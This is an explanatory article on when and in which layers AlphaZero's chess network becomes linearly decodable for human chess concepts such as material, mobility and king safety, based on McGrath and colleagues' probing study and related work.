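# When AlphaZero learned human chess concepts during training

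## What is AlphaZero and how does it learn chess?

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind, an AI company in London, presented it in December 2017. For decades, the strongest chess programs had combined a very fast search through possible moves with a scoring formula that people wrote and tuned by hand. AlphaZero had no such formula and began with the rules of the game and random moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that it later played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none.

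Human players discuss chess through concepts such as material (who has the more valuable pieces), mobility and king safety. Nobody programmed these into AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether something corresponding to them forms in the program's neural network during training, and when. They examined copies of the network saved during a run of one million training steps, each step being one update of the network. Many of the concepts became readable from the network's internal numbers at about step 32,000, close to a sudden change in its choice of openings.

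### The network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters but not the form of the calculation. AlphaZero's chess network takes a position and outputs a forecast of the game's result and a probability for each possible move. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

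AlphaZero receives the position as a stack of 119 grids, each 8×8 (7,616 numbers in total). Twelve of the grids show where the pieces stand, one for each of the six types of piece on each side. For instance, the grid for the player's own knights has a 1 on every square occupied by one of them and a 0 everywhere else. Two more grids record whether the position has occurred before. The input includes these 14 grids for the current position and for each of the seven preceding ones, which makes 112. The remaining seven hold the side to move, the castling rights, the number of moves played and the count towards the fifty-move rule. The program always orients the board so that the side to move plays from the bottom up. The input gives the type and location of every piece but not its value.

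Between input and output lie 20 successive processing stages, called blocks or layers. Each block ends in 256 numbers for every square of the board, 16,384 in total, and these numbers are its activations. A block takes the activations of the block before it, computes a correction from them, adds the correction on, and replaces any negative result with zero:

zₗ = max(0, zₗ₋₁ + gₗ(zₗ₋₁))

Here zₗ is the activations of block l and gₗ is the correction. (The program also caps each activation at 15 to keep the numbers stable.) Because the old activations pass through alongside the correction, information computed early can survive into later blocks. Each block computes its correction in two rounds, and in each round the new values for a square depend only on that square and its eight neighbours. Information therefore travels at most two squares per block, so the network needs more than one block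 to relate a bishop on a1 to a king on h8.

After block 20, the calculation splits into a policy head and a value head. The policy head gives a probability for each of 4,672 moves, covering 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. These probabilities are called the prior because they are computed before any look-ahead. The value head gives a single number between −1 (a certain loss for the side to move) and +1 (a certain win).

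### One turn of the training loop

Training runs two processes side by side. One plays games using a recent copy of the network, and the other trains the network on positions from those games.

To choose each move in these self-play games, AlphaZero runs a look-ahead procedure called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) rather than simply playing the move with the highest prior. The search runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path through a tree of continuations, and at every position it picks a move that combines a high prior, few visits so far and good values in earlier simulations. When it reaches the edge of the tree, the network evaluates the position there, and the search averages that value into its estimates for the moves that led to it. Moves that keep turning out well get more visits. After 800 simulations, each move's share of the visits becomes the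 search's own probability for that move.

The search can correct a poor prior. Suppose the prior gives only 5% to a capture that wins a queen. The first simulations to try the capture return high values, so later ones try it more often, and it might finish with 600 of the 800 visits, or 75%. This works only if the value head already rates positions with an extra queen highly, or if the simulations reach checkmate, where the rules determine the result.

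For the first thirty plies (a ply is one move by one side), the program chooses moves at random, favoring those its search visited more often. After that, it plays the most-visited move. It also adds random noise to the prior, and both kinds of randomness keep the games varied. In 80% of games, a side resigns once its expected score falls to 5% or less. The other 20% run to the end, with a cap of 512 plies.

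When a game is over, its positions go into a buffer that holds the latest one million. Each carries two labels: the visit shares from the search, written π, and the final result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. New games push old ones out. A training step then draws a batch of 4,096 positions from the buffer, with a limit of about 30 from any one game because neighbouring positions are so alike. For each position the network computes its prior p and value v, and the program measures how far they are off:

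error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the value head gave 0.3 and the side to move went on to win, the term is 0.7², or 0.49; if it gave 0.9, the term is 0.01. The second term sums over all moves and is smallest when the prior equals the visit shares. The third term penalises large parameters, where θ stands for all the parameters and c is a small constant. To complete the step, the program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average error over the batch.

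As the network improves, its searches improve, and better searches produce better labels for training it. At the start, the network's outputs are nearly random, so the only reliable information comes from the results of finished games, and everything else the network learns builds on those results. The training error has no term that rewards playing like a human.

### What 32,000 steps amount to

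AlphaZero's 2017 chess run lasted 700,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues trained for one million, a length they call arbitrary. Every 1,000 steps, the program replaced the network that plays the games with the current one, so the games came from a network up to 1,000 steps behind the one being trained. The study examined the copies saved at these points, called checkpoints.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, also matters for reading any timeline from this run. It began at 0.2, and the program cut it tenfold at four fixed points.

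| Training steps | Learning rate | Positions drawn by the end of the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100k | 0.2 | 410 million |
| 100k to 300k | 0.02 | 1.23 billion |
| 300k to 500k | 0.002 | 2.05 billion |
| 500k to 700k | 0.0002 | 2.87 billion |
| 700k to 1,000k | 0.00002 | 4.10 billion |

Step 32,000 (32k) is 3.2% of the way through the run and falls in the first row, well before any cut. By then the program had drawn 32,000 × 4,096 positions, about 131 million, possibly some more than once, and had replaced the self-play network 32 times.

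Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero's 2017 run took nine hours and 44 million games to complete 700,000 training steps, with 5,000 specialised chips playing the games and 64 updating the network. At that average pace, 32,000 steps would take about 25 minutes and two million games. This is a rough estimate, because the pace may have varied during the run and the later run may have been faster or slower. In 2017, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish only after about 300,000 steps, so at 32,000 steps it was still far from full strength.

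### Why McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero

The team came from DeepMind and Google Brain and included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. It released a preprint in November 2021 and published the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), a year later in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

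Researchers had already found human concepts inside other neural networks. Some single units in an image classifier responded to mountain tops or snow, and language models contained traces of sentence grammar. But those networks had learned from photographs and texts that people made, and people had also chosen the classifier's categories, so the human concepts could have come from the data. That explanation doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which never trained on human games. AlphaZero also plays better than any person, while the earlier networks did not outperform people at their tasks, so it might well have learned concepts that no person uses. McGrath and colleagues argue that if human concepts appear even in AlphaZero, they are likely to appear elsewhere.

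The first half of this reasoning is strong. People supplied the rules, the grid layout and the division of pieces into types, but none of these contains piece values or the idea of an exposed king. The inference to other systems is weaker. Human players developed their concepts over centuries of trying to win the same game under the same rules, so a program with the same aim could be expected to arrive at some of them. Few other fields have such a close match between human and machine goals.

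McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's network alone, with the search switched off. They used the network's prior directly, which does not always favour the move AlphaZero would play after 800 simulations, although training keeps pulling the prior towards the search's choice. In the preprint, they describe their aim as capturing the "intuitive" side of chess play, as opposed to calculation. Much of AlphaZero's skill is in the network, although its superhuman strength comes from the network and search together. The search covers about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it depends on the network to pick out the few lines worth examining.

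### The concepts, as Stockfish 8 scores them

To look for concepts in the network, the team defined a concept as any function, written in advance, that turns a position into a number or a yes/no answer. A simple example is "has both bishops", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. They wrote 116 such functions themselves, for features such as forks, pins and passed pawns. For broader ideas they used Stockfish 8, whose scoring formula is a weighted sum of many hand-written terms. They chose this version because a 2019 book by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, *Game Changer*, had already compared its play with AlphaZero's at length.

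Six of the Stockfish terms recur throughout the study:

- Material adds up the values of the pieces on the board, using a fixed value for each type of piece that changes with the phase of the game.
- Imbalance compares how many pieces of each type the two sides have and adjusts for combinations, for example by rewarding a pair of bishops over a bishop and a knight.
- Mobility depends on how many squares a side's pieces attack.
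- King safety weighs the number and type of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king against the shelter the king has, with penalties for such things as standing on a wing without pawns.
- Threats covers pieces in danger, such as an undefended piece or one that an enemy pawn can safely advance to attack.
- Space counts the squares in the middle four files, on a side's own second to fourth ranks, that are safe for its knights and bishops; the entry *Space* on the Chessprogramming wiki adds that a square behind one of the side's own pawns counts twice.

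Stockfish calculates most of these terms for each side and subtracts one side's value from the other's, so a threats score of zero means that the threats are balanced, not that there are none. It also has a middlegame and an endgame version of each term, and blends the two according to how far the game has progressed. The study mostly uses the blended difference. The total score combines all the terms into a single evaluation of the position.

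These formulas are one team's way of putting human ideas into code, and they are now dated. Stockfish's developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1 and now evaluate positions only with neural networks. Even when the hand-written evaluation was in use, it was reliable only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, so Stockfish ran an extra search to resolve those moves before applying it. A result for "king safety" in the study therefore applies only to Stockfish 8's king safety score. A network could handle exposed kings very well in some other way and still match that score poorly.

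## How can a probe show when a network has learned a concept?

Stockfish 8 can compute a king safety score for any chess position, and AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 activations for the same position at each of its 20 blocks. A linear probe estimates the score with a weighted sum of one block's activations. A researcher fits the weights to bring the sum as close as possible to the score, without changing the network. If the sum also comes close on positions left out of the fitting, the concept is decodable from that block. McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept at every block in a series of training checkpoints, and could then see roughly when each concept became decodable.

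### Fitting a probe

The study covered 209 concepts, so there were 4,180 probes for each checkpoint. Stockfish 8 supplied 93 of the concepts, which are versions of 13 terms for different sides and phases of the game. The 13 terms are the six described above, the total score, and the terms for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and passed pawns.

The team's own 116 functions are narrower. Many count a feature, such as isolated pawns, or test for one, such as whether the opponent could give mate in one if it were their turn. A few do not strictly fit the definition of a concept as a function of the position, because they record whether the human player went on to capture on a particular square, which the position alone does not determine.

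The team took 100,000 random games from ChessBase's large database of human games, computed the concepts for every position, and removed duplicates. Each numerical concept had 100,000 positions for fitting, 30,000 for choosing a setting described below, and 30,000 for the final test. For yes/no concepts, half the positions in each set were yes and half were no. Some concepts are rare, so the smallest fitting set had 50,363 positions. Because the team drew individual positions rather than whole games, two positions from the same game could land in the fitting set and the test set, which would make the test slightly too easy. The effect is probably small, since the sample includes only one or two positions from the average game.

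The probe's prediction for a position is

g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

where the z's are the activations of one block, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The fitting procedure looks for the weights and the constant that minimise

(1/N) Σ (g − c)² + λ(Σ|w| + |b|)

Here c is the true concept score, N is the number of positions, and the first sum runs over all of them. The first part is the average squared error. The second part, called an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the weights and multiplies the total by a small number λ.

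With 16,384 weights and at most 100,000 positions, a probe without the penalty could fit accidents of the sample. For example, one activation might happen to be high whenever the king is safe in those positions, but not in other games. The penalty adds λ for every unit of weight, so an activation gets a weight only if the weight lowers the average error by more than it adds to the penalty. Most weights end up at exactly zero, which is what "sparse" means. (A penalty on the squares of the weights would shrink them all but remove few.) The team tried three values of λ between 0.003 and 0.01 for numerical concepts, and 0.01 and 0.1 for yes/no concepts, and kept whichever worked best on positions set aside for this choice.

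A second reason to keep the probe simple is that a large enough probe could compute king safety directly from the locations of the pieces. It would then succeed at every checkpoint, even on an untrained network, so its success would not show what AlphaZero had learned.

For a yes/no concept, the weighted sum is put through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A result above 0.5 counts as a yes. The error and the penalty have the same form as before.

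### Scoring a probe

For numerical concepts, the score is r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − average of c)²

The following five positions are invented. Their concept scores average 1.

| Position | Concept score c | Prediction g | Squared error | Squared distance of c from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
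| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | −2 | −1 | 1 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 5 | 20 |

So r² = 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Perfect predictions would give 1, and always guessing the average would give 0. Because the errors are squared, a single large miss can lower r² a lot. If the probe had been exactly right on B to E but had predicted 0 for A, the total squared error would be 16 and r² would be 0.20.

For yes/no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1. A probe that is right on 85% of balanced positions scores 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70, and coin-flipping scores 0. McGrath and colleagues chose this scale to let readers compare yes/no and numerical concepts directly, but the comparison is loose. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the same 85% gives an average squared error of 0.15, against 0.25 for always guessing one half, so the probe's r² is 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.40. The choice of scale alone can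 therefore make a yes/no concept look better decoded than a numerical one.

The team then plotted the scores for each concept on a grid, with training steps along one axis and blocks along the other, and called this a what-when-where plot. A rise in score along the training axis shows when the network learned the concept, and a rise along the block axis shows which blocks compute it.

McGrath and colleagues argue that any difference between two checkpoints must come from the network, because the positions and the fitting procedure are the same each time. This is right, but the difference may only be one of scale. The penalty applies to the probe's weights, so if training merely doubles the size of some activation, a probe can use it with half the weight and half the penalty. Unless the activations are first put on a common scale, this could account for part of a rise in r².

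### Three baselines

The plots include two baselines along their edges. One is the raw input, shown as layer zero, where the probe works directly from the 7,616 numbers that describe the position. The number of pieces a side has is already a simple sum of those numbers, so decoding it from block 10 would not show that the network had learned it. The other baseline is the untrained network at step 0. Its parameters are random, but its blocks still mix each square with its neighbours and spread the input over more than twice as many numbers, and some of those mixtures could help a probe by chance. Only probe accuracy above this second baseline can be attributed to training.

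The random-label baseline replaces the concept score with a random number for each position. McGrath and colleagues report that the probe's score was then zero everywhere. No probe can predict fresh random numbers for new positions, so this result mainly confirms that nothing had leaked from the fitting set into the test set.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a more demanding control. They probed an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to link two opposite edges with a chain of pieces. Besides the ordinary probes, they fitted probes to boards whose cells they had scrambled, using the same random rearrangement for every board. The scrambled boards hold the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. Only accuracy above what a probe reaches on scrambled boards counts as evidence that the network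 has learned the concept.

As the scrambled boards suggest, a network cannot add information about king safety that the position did not already contain, because it computes everything from its input. It can only lose information or make it easier to extract. For example, whether a bishop can capture the enemy queen depends on the squares the two pieces occupy and on the squares between them being empty. The input marks each piece's square with a 1, but a weighted sum of the input cannot express that combination. If a block has already computed which squares the bishop attacks and marked the queen as attacked, a single weight on that activation is enough.

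McGrath and colleagues make this precise with predictive V-information, the information available to an observer who can use only a certain class of functions. For an observer limited to weighted sums, it is proportional to the r² of the best such sum. In this study, then, a concept counts as "learned" at the point in training when the network's computation makes it accessible to a simple probe.

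### What a date from a probe is worth

A probe for a concept can succeed even if the network represents only something correlated with that concept. A side with an extra queen usually has more mobility, so a probe could predict mobility to some extent from a network that encoded only material. When the scores for several concepts rise at about the same time during training, one change inside the network could therefore be raising the scores of all the concepts correlated with it. The strength of the correlation limits this effect. If material and mobility had a correlation of 0.6, a probe that used material alone could reach an r² of at most 0.6², or 0.36, for mobility. An r² of 0.75 would require a correlation of about 0.87.

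In one of the team's results, a probe tracked something slightly different from its target, Stockfish's total score. The team examined the positions where the probe's errors were largest. In all 12 of these where the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula still counts a queen that is about to be captured, because Stockfish's search handles captures separately. AlphaZero's activations apparently already reflect the coming loss.

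McGrath and colleagues concede that testing on new positions can show that a correlated feature carries over to those positions, but not whether the network computes the concept. The usual remedy is to change only the concept and watch the output. They give two reasons for not doing so. First, chess concepts are entangled. If a queen is shielding its own king from an enemy rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so the edit changes two concepts at once. Second, the alternative is to alter the activations that the probe relies on and observe the later blocks. That would test whether the network uses those activations, but the altered values might be unlike anything a real position produces, and the later blocks might then compute nonsense.

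The worry about nonsense is reasonable, but other researchers have since tried interventions on chess networks. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) evaluated probes as a tool for editing the hidden state of a chess-playing transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes 2024 work by Adam Karvonen showing that a network trained only on lists of chess moves represents the board and uses that representation. Nobody has published a comparable test on the AlphaZero checkpoints, so the dates show only when a probe could first decode each concept from the network.

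Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested whether a probe's accuracy indicates how much a concept matters to play, using Stockfish's newer neural network. To measure importance without probes, they removed one concept at a time from the training data, for instance every position in which only one side had a pair of bishops, and measured how much weaker the resulting program played. They also included a concept they expected to be useless, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. They concluded that reading a linear probe's accuracy as a sign of a concept's importance is "somewhat unreliable", and recommended more complex probes. Stockfish's network is much shallower than AlphaZero's, so the size of the problem may differ, but the warning applies to any claim that a concept must matter to play because a probe can decode it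 accurately.

A program may also start using a concept at a different point in training from when a probe can first decode it. Lovering and colleagues tested a Hex program on boards it could win only by applying a particular concept, and ran both these tests and their probes on 21 checkpoints. On average, the program began to do better on the boards before the probes began to improve. They attribute this to the search finding the right moves first and the network learning the concept later, as it trained on the search's choices. They did not test that explanation by intervening either.

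McGrath and colleagues say plainly that there is no point between r² = 0 and r² = 1 at which a concept is definitely present. Suppose a concept scores 0.05 at 16,000 steps, 0.30 at 32,000, 0.60 at 64,000 and 0.75 at 128,000, where it levels off. Someone who requires a score of 0.2 will date the concept to 32,000 steps, someone who requires 0.5 will date it to 64,000, and someone who requires nine tenths of the final score will date it to 128,000. McGrath and colleagues look instead at the shape of the curve, and say that a sharp jump to a high score seems to them stronger evidence than any particular value. This is sensible, but dating a concept this way requires judging where the curve bends. Lovering and colleagues dated the start of learning to the first checkpoint that improved on the baseline by 5%, a rule that is arbitrary but at least treats every concept alike.

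Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, partly because of the penalty. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that marks a capturable queen by raising one of 64 activations, one for each square the queen could occupy. The penalty grows with each weight a probe uses, and a queen rarely stands on some squares, so training favors a probe that covers the common squares and ignores the rest. Its score falls below 1 even though the network marks the capturable queen every time. The team suspects that this lowers scores most for pawn concepts, because there are more pawns than other pieces. Many of the low-scoring concepts do involve pawns.

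The team found that one side's material, counted as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, was easy to decode even from the raw input. The difference between the two sides' material was not, although it is also a weighted sum of the input. A rough calculation suggests that the penalty on the probe's weights explains this. An exact probe for one side needs a weight of 9 on each of the 64 possible queen squares, 5 on each rook square and so on, 1,328 in total. At the smallest λ, 0.003, the penalty is about 4. One side's material varies from 39 points to almost nothing over a game, so the probe reduces the error by much more than the penalty adds. For the difference, the penalty doubles to about 8, but the sides are seldom more than a few points apart, so always predicting the average may give a lower total loss. In this case, training produces a compact version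 of a sum that could already be computed from the input.

A concept may also be present in a form that no weighted sum can recover. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) uses the same kind of probe on small chess-playing networks and notes that nothing guarantees that a network stores its knowledge linearly. McGrath and colleagues agree that better probes are possible and list several candidates, but they chose simple probes because a more flexible one may compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. A concept could therefore have been in the network for some time before a sparse linear probe found it, and a flat curve is poor evidence that the network never learned it.

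Using Stockfish 8 as the standard creates a different problem, because some of its concepts combine fact with opinion. Whether both sides have a rook or queen on the same open file is a matter of fact, but the score for threats also depends on how much each threat is considered to be worth. If a threats probe does badly, the network may not be computing threats, or it may be valuing them differently. McGrath and colleagues reply that probes could predict quite accurately whether a side can capture the enemy queen and whether it faces mate in one, so the network evidently does compute threats, and the shortfall must come from how it values or encodes them. The researchers accept that the choice of Stockfish 8 is arbitrary and that no grandmaster's judgement would match its formula. Their reply works where a narrower concept can be tested, but king safety has only partial substitutes, such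 as the number of attacked squares around the king.

### Unfamiliar positions

All the probes used positions from human games, which AlphaZero never saw in training. The team chose these positions to keep the test the same for every checkpoint. If they had used each checkpoint's own games, the positions would have changed as the play improved, and r² would have changed with them. In the worked example above, the average squared error was 1 and the concept's variance was 4, so r² was 0.75. With the same errors on positions where the variance was only 2, r² would drop to 0.50, although the probe was no worse.

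Because the probes use a fixed set of positions from human games, they test the earliest checkpoints on positions those networks would hardly ever reach. AlphaZero's first training positions came from completely random games, full of undefended pieces and wandering kings. A young network might track threats well in those positions but not in an orderly middlegame between two club players, and the probe would then date the concept too late. Hammersborg and Strümke say more generally that probing examples should represent what the program meets in its own environment. Running the probes on a second fixed set, taken from self-play games, would show how much the choice of positions matters, but McGrath and colleagues report results only for the human set.

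*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) directly tested how a probe performs on unfamiliar positions. The study used a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. The model plays much worse at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces before the game, which makes memorised openings useless but leaves the strategic ideas intact.

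The study used six concepts. The standard chess positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts had labelled by theme. For Chess960, the team built a set of 240 positions, 40 for each concept, labelled by players rated above 2200. They fitted three kinds of probe at four of the network's 18 layers: a sparse "concept vector", a logistic regression like the one in the AlphaZero study, and a small neural network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for probes fitted on standard positions and tested on other standard positions and on Chess960 positions.

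| Concept | Concept vector | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance of the a, b and c pawns | 83.3 → 76.5 | 77.0 → 72.5 | 63.4 → 56.2 |
| Advance of the f, g and h pawns | 84.6 → 75.8 | 77.2 → 70.4 | 65.3 → 59.2 |
| Center control | 77.2 → 72.9 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 57.2 → 51.9 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 → 72.4 | 79.6 → 67.9 | 62.3 → 53.1 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 → 71.3 | 72.9 → 63.3 | 59.8 → 53.4 |
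| Pawn play in the center | 85.7 → 74.6 | 81.8 → 72.6 | 66.8 → 56.7 |

Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons. The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the drops in the table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6, and only four exceed ten points. With 40 positive examples per concept, chance could easily change a single result by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a drop in all 18.

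Lomasov and colleagues, who presented the work in the Creative AI track of NeurIPS 2025, conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract grasp of the concepts. Their results don't support so strong a claim. The experts who labelled the Chess960 positions may have applied the themes a little differently from those who made the older collection, which would lower the scores whatever the network had learned. The probe could also have caused the lower scores. If knight outposts in standard chess usually occur with certain pawn structures, a probe may have partly learned to detect those structures, even if the network also encodes outposts in a general way. Most of the signal also remained in Chess960. If guessing gives 50%, the concept vector for knight outposts kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

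Lomasov and colleagues also trained probes on Chess960 positions alone. For several concepts, these probes did worse on Chess960 than probes trained on standard chess. The researchers take this as a sign that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to parse, but the Chess960 probes had only 240 positions to learn from, which could also explain the result.

The study examined a single finished network, so it can't show when the network learned a concept. It is relevant to AlphaZero because McGrath and colleagues took their fitting and test positions from the same archive of human games. Their test rules out a probe that has memorised its 100,000 positions, but not one that depends on the pawn shields and castled kings common in such games. A king safety probe could improve sharply at some checkpoint because the network had begun to encode those familiar arrangements, even if it still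 couldn't recognise an exposed king in an unfamiliar position. The AlphaZero team could check this with Chess960 positions, because Stockfish's terms are programs that can score them without expert labels.

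## When does each chess concept become decodable, and in which layers?

Probes predict most concepts poorly from every block of AlphaZero's network until about 32,000 training steps, when the scores begin to climb. From then on, a typical concept is hard to decode from the first block, becomes easier with each block up to about the tenth, and keeps roughly the same score through block 20. McGrath and colleagues describe this as a consistent pattern in "many" of their plots, but they don't say how many.

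"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" infers from the flat stretch after block 10 that the network has finished computing these concepts by then. The later blocks must then be selecting moves or computing features outside the list of concepts. If so, the 209 concepts mostly describe what the first half of the network computes.

### Stockfish's total score

McGrath and colleagues give the most figures for Stockfish 8's total score. The r² of the probe that predicts this score is very low early in training and starts to increase substantially only after 16,000 steps. At 64,000 steps it exceeds 0.75 in the blocks past the tenth, and at 128,000 steps it levels off. An r² of 0.75 means the probe's typical error is half what it would be if it always predicted the average score.

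The researchers find this accuracy surprising because the total combines all of Stockfish's terms. However, material probably accounts for much of the variation in the total, since a missing rook outweighs almost any difference in space or pawn structure. A probe could therefore do well with material and a rough estimate of the rest.

The timing is only approximate because the steps the researchers name (16k, 32k, 64k and 128k) double each time. A rise "at about 32k" could have begun anywhere between 16k and 32k, during which the program trained on some 66 million positions. The plateau may also be partly due to the training schedule, because a tenfold cut in the learning rate at 100,000 steps slowed further changes in the parameters, and 128k is the next step the researchers name.

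McGrath and colleagues describe the curves for the other concepts mostly in words. The table collects their statements from the preprint and the journal article. A dash means they say nothing specific on that point.

| Concept | Over training | Across the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Rises after 16k, above 0.75 from 64k, level from 128k | Rises to about block 10, then level |
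| King safety | Sharp rise at about 32k | – |
| Mobility | Sharp rise at about 32k | – |
| Threats | Sharp rise at about 32k, decline later | Peaks in an early block, then falls steeply |
| The side to move is in check | – | Rises over the early blocks |
| A side can capture the enemy queen | High after training | Rises over the early blocks |
| The opponent threatens mate in one | High after training | Rises through the whole network |
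| One side's material, counted 1-3-3-5-9 | High from step 0 | High in every block and in the raw input |
| Difference in material, counted 1-3-3-5-9 | Decodable only after training | Rises with depth |
| Stockfish's material score | Fades in late blocks, by one account after 100k | Peaks in an early block, then falls steeply |
| Imbalance | – | Peaks in an early block; not decodable from block 20 |
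| Own pawns on the colour of a side's only bishop | Low even at its peak | Low even at its peak |

King safety, mobility and threats all depend on which squares the pieces attack. A linear probe can't extract that from the raw input, so an accurate probe for any of these scores must use something the network has computed.

A piece is pinned when it stands between an enemy attacker and its own king, with nothing else on the line between them. The team wrote ten functions for pins, one for each type of piece on each side, and included the pinned pawn among the eight plots in the paper's main figure. But the text gives no date or score for pins, so we can say only that they may follow the common pattern.

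### How threats build up over the first blocks

Checks, queen captures and threats become easier to decode over the early blocks of the trained network. This is partly because a possible capture can be decoded from the first blocks only if the capturing piece is near its target. Captures from further away become decodable in later blocks.

McGrath and colleagues found signs of this in the finished network with a method that needs no list of concepts. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates the 256 activations of each square with a weighted sum of 36 fixed patterns:

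activations at a square ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆

The f's are patterns shared by all squares and positions, and the ω's are non-negative weights. The team fitted the patterns to 10,000 positions, separately for each block. They then shaded each square of a board by the weight of a single pattern and tried to work out what the pattern meant.

In block 1, one pattern marks squares that a piece can reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away and only towards the upper right of the board. In block 3, the weight of another pattern grows with the number of enemy pieces that can move to a square, which would help in working out exchanges. McGrath and colleagues caution that these interpretations need a quantitative test before anyone treats them as definitive. Most of the patterns in the later blocks have no explanation.

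Distance can explain only the first part of the rise. If the network covers three squares after block 1 and two more with each further block, it covers seven squares by block 3, which is the length of the longest possible move. Where a score keeps rising up to about block 10, it is probably because the concept takes several steps to compute. The network might first find which squares a piece attacks, then whether the target has a defender, and then what an exchange would win.

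### Three ways to count material

Material can look like an early or a late concept, depending on how it is measured. A probe can read one side's piece count from the raw input, so the count is decodable at every checkpoint and its early appearance doesn't reflect learning. The difference between the two sides' counts becomes decodable only after training, once the network stores it compactly enough for a sparse probe, and the probe's score rises in deeper layers.

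Stockfish's own material score also includes terms that depend on the position. In well-trained checkpoints, probes predict it best from an early block and much less well from later ones. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that this decline in later blocks appears after 100,000 steps. They connect it with Sadler and Regan's observation, in their book, that AlphaZero evaluates material imbalances differently from Stockfish 8.

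The 100,000-step date is less certain than it seems because the preprint's labels are inconsistent. Its paragraph on material cites a plot that two other passages describe as showing imbalance, and one of those passages places the decline "at all points in training". In the journal article, McGrath and colleagues caption what appears to be the same plot as material and place the decline after 100,000 steps. The preprint lists both the material and imbalance scores among those that fade in the later blocks, so the fading is not in doubt. But it would be unwise to base an argument on the date, especially as the learning rate fell at exactly that point.

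If Stockfish's material score does become harder to decode in deeper layers while the simple material difference becomes easier, the network may still represent who has more pieces but value those pieces differently from Stockfish. That would fit Sadler and Regan's observation. But a change in how the network stores the values would produce the same plots.

### Why some concepts fade in the later blocks

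Threats and imbalance also score highest in an early block and then drop steeply. McGrath and colleagues could not decode imbalance at all from block 20.

Whatever an early block computes carries through to the end unless a later block changes it, so these drops in score mean that later blocks have altered the activations the probe relied on. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the concept in a further calculation and then discard it, or may convert it into a form that no weighted sum can recover.

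As a simplified example of the first, suppose one activation holds a threats score of 0.3 and another holds a mobility score of 0.2. If a later block replaces both with their sum, 0.5, a probe can still recover the sum but not the threats score. A similar merging would explain why Stockfish's total score stays decodable after block 10 while its threats component does not.

The team also followed individual activations of the finished network from block to block, using 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to measure which pieces tend to be on which squares when each activation is high. One activation at the square e4 goes with a pair of opposing central pawns in all 20 blocks. Another at the same square goes with an enemy light-squared bishop in the center in block 1, with an enemy pawn on e4 in later blocks, and finally with a knight on c3 that attacks e4. These two activations, out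 of 16,384, illustrate that the network preserves some features and overwrites others, but they don't show that overwriting causes the drop in how well threats can be decoded.

According to the journal article, the probe's fit to Stockfish's threats score also worsens as AlphaZero becomes stronger, after improving at first. AlphaZero may have come to evaluate threats differently from Stockfish, but it probably did not stop computing them, since probes for narrower threat concepts remain accurate.

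Because of these drops, someone who looked only at AlphaZero's last layer, a common way to study networks, would miss imbalance entirely and underestimate how much the network computes about threats.

### Concepts that stay low, and the bishop pair

Some concepts never become decodable to any useful degree. A few score near zero at every checkpoint, and others improve only slightly. Pawn concepts are over-represented among them, which McGrath and colleagues attribute to the penalty on the probe's weights.

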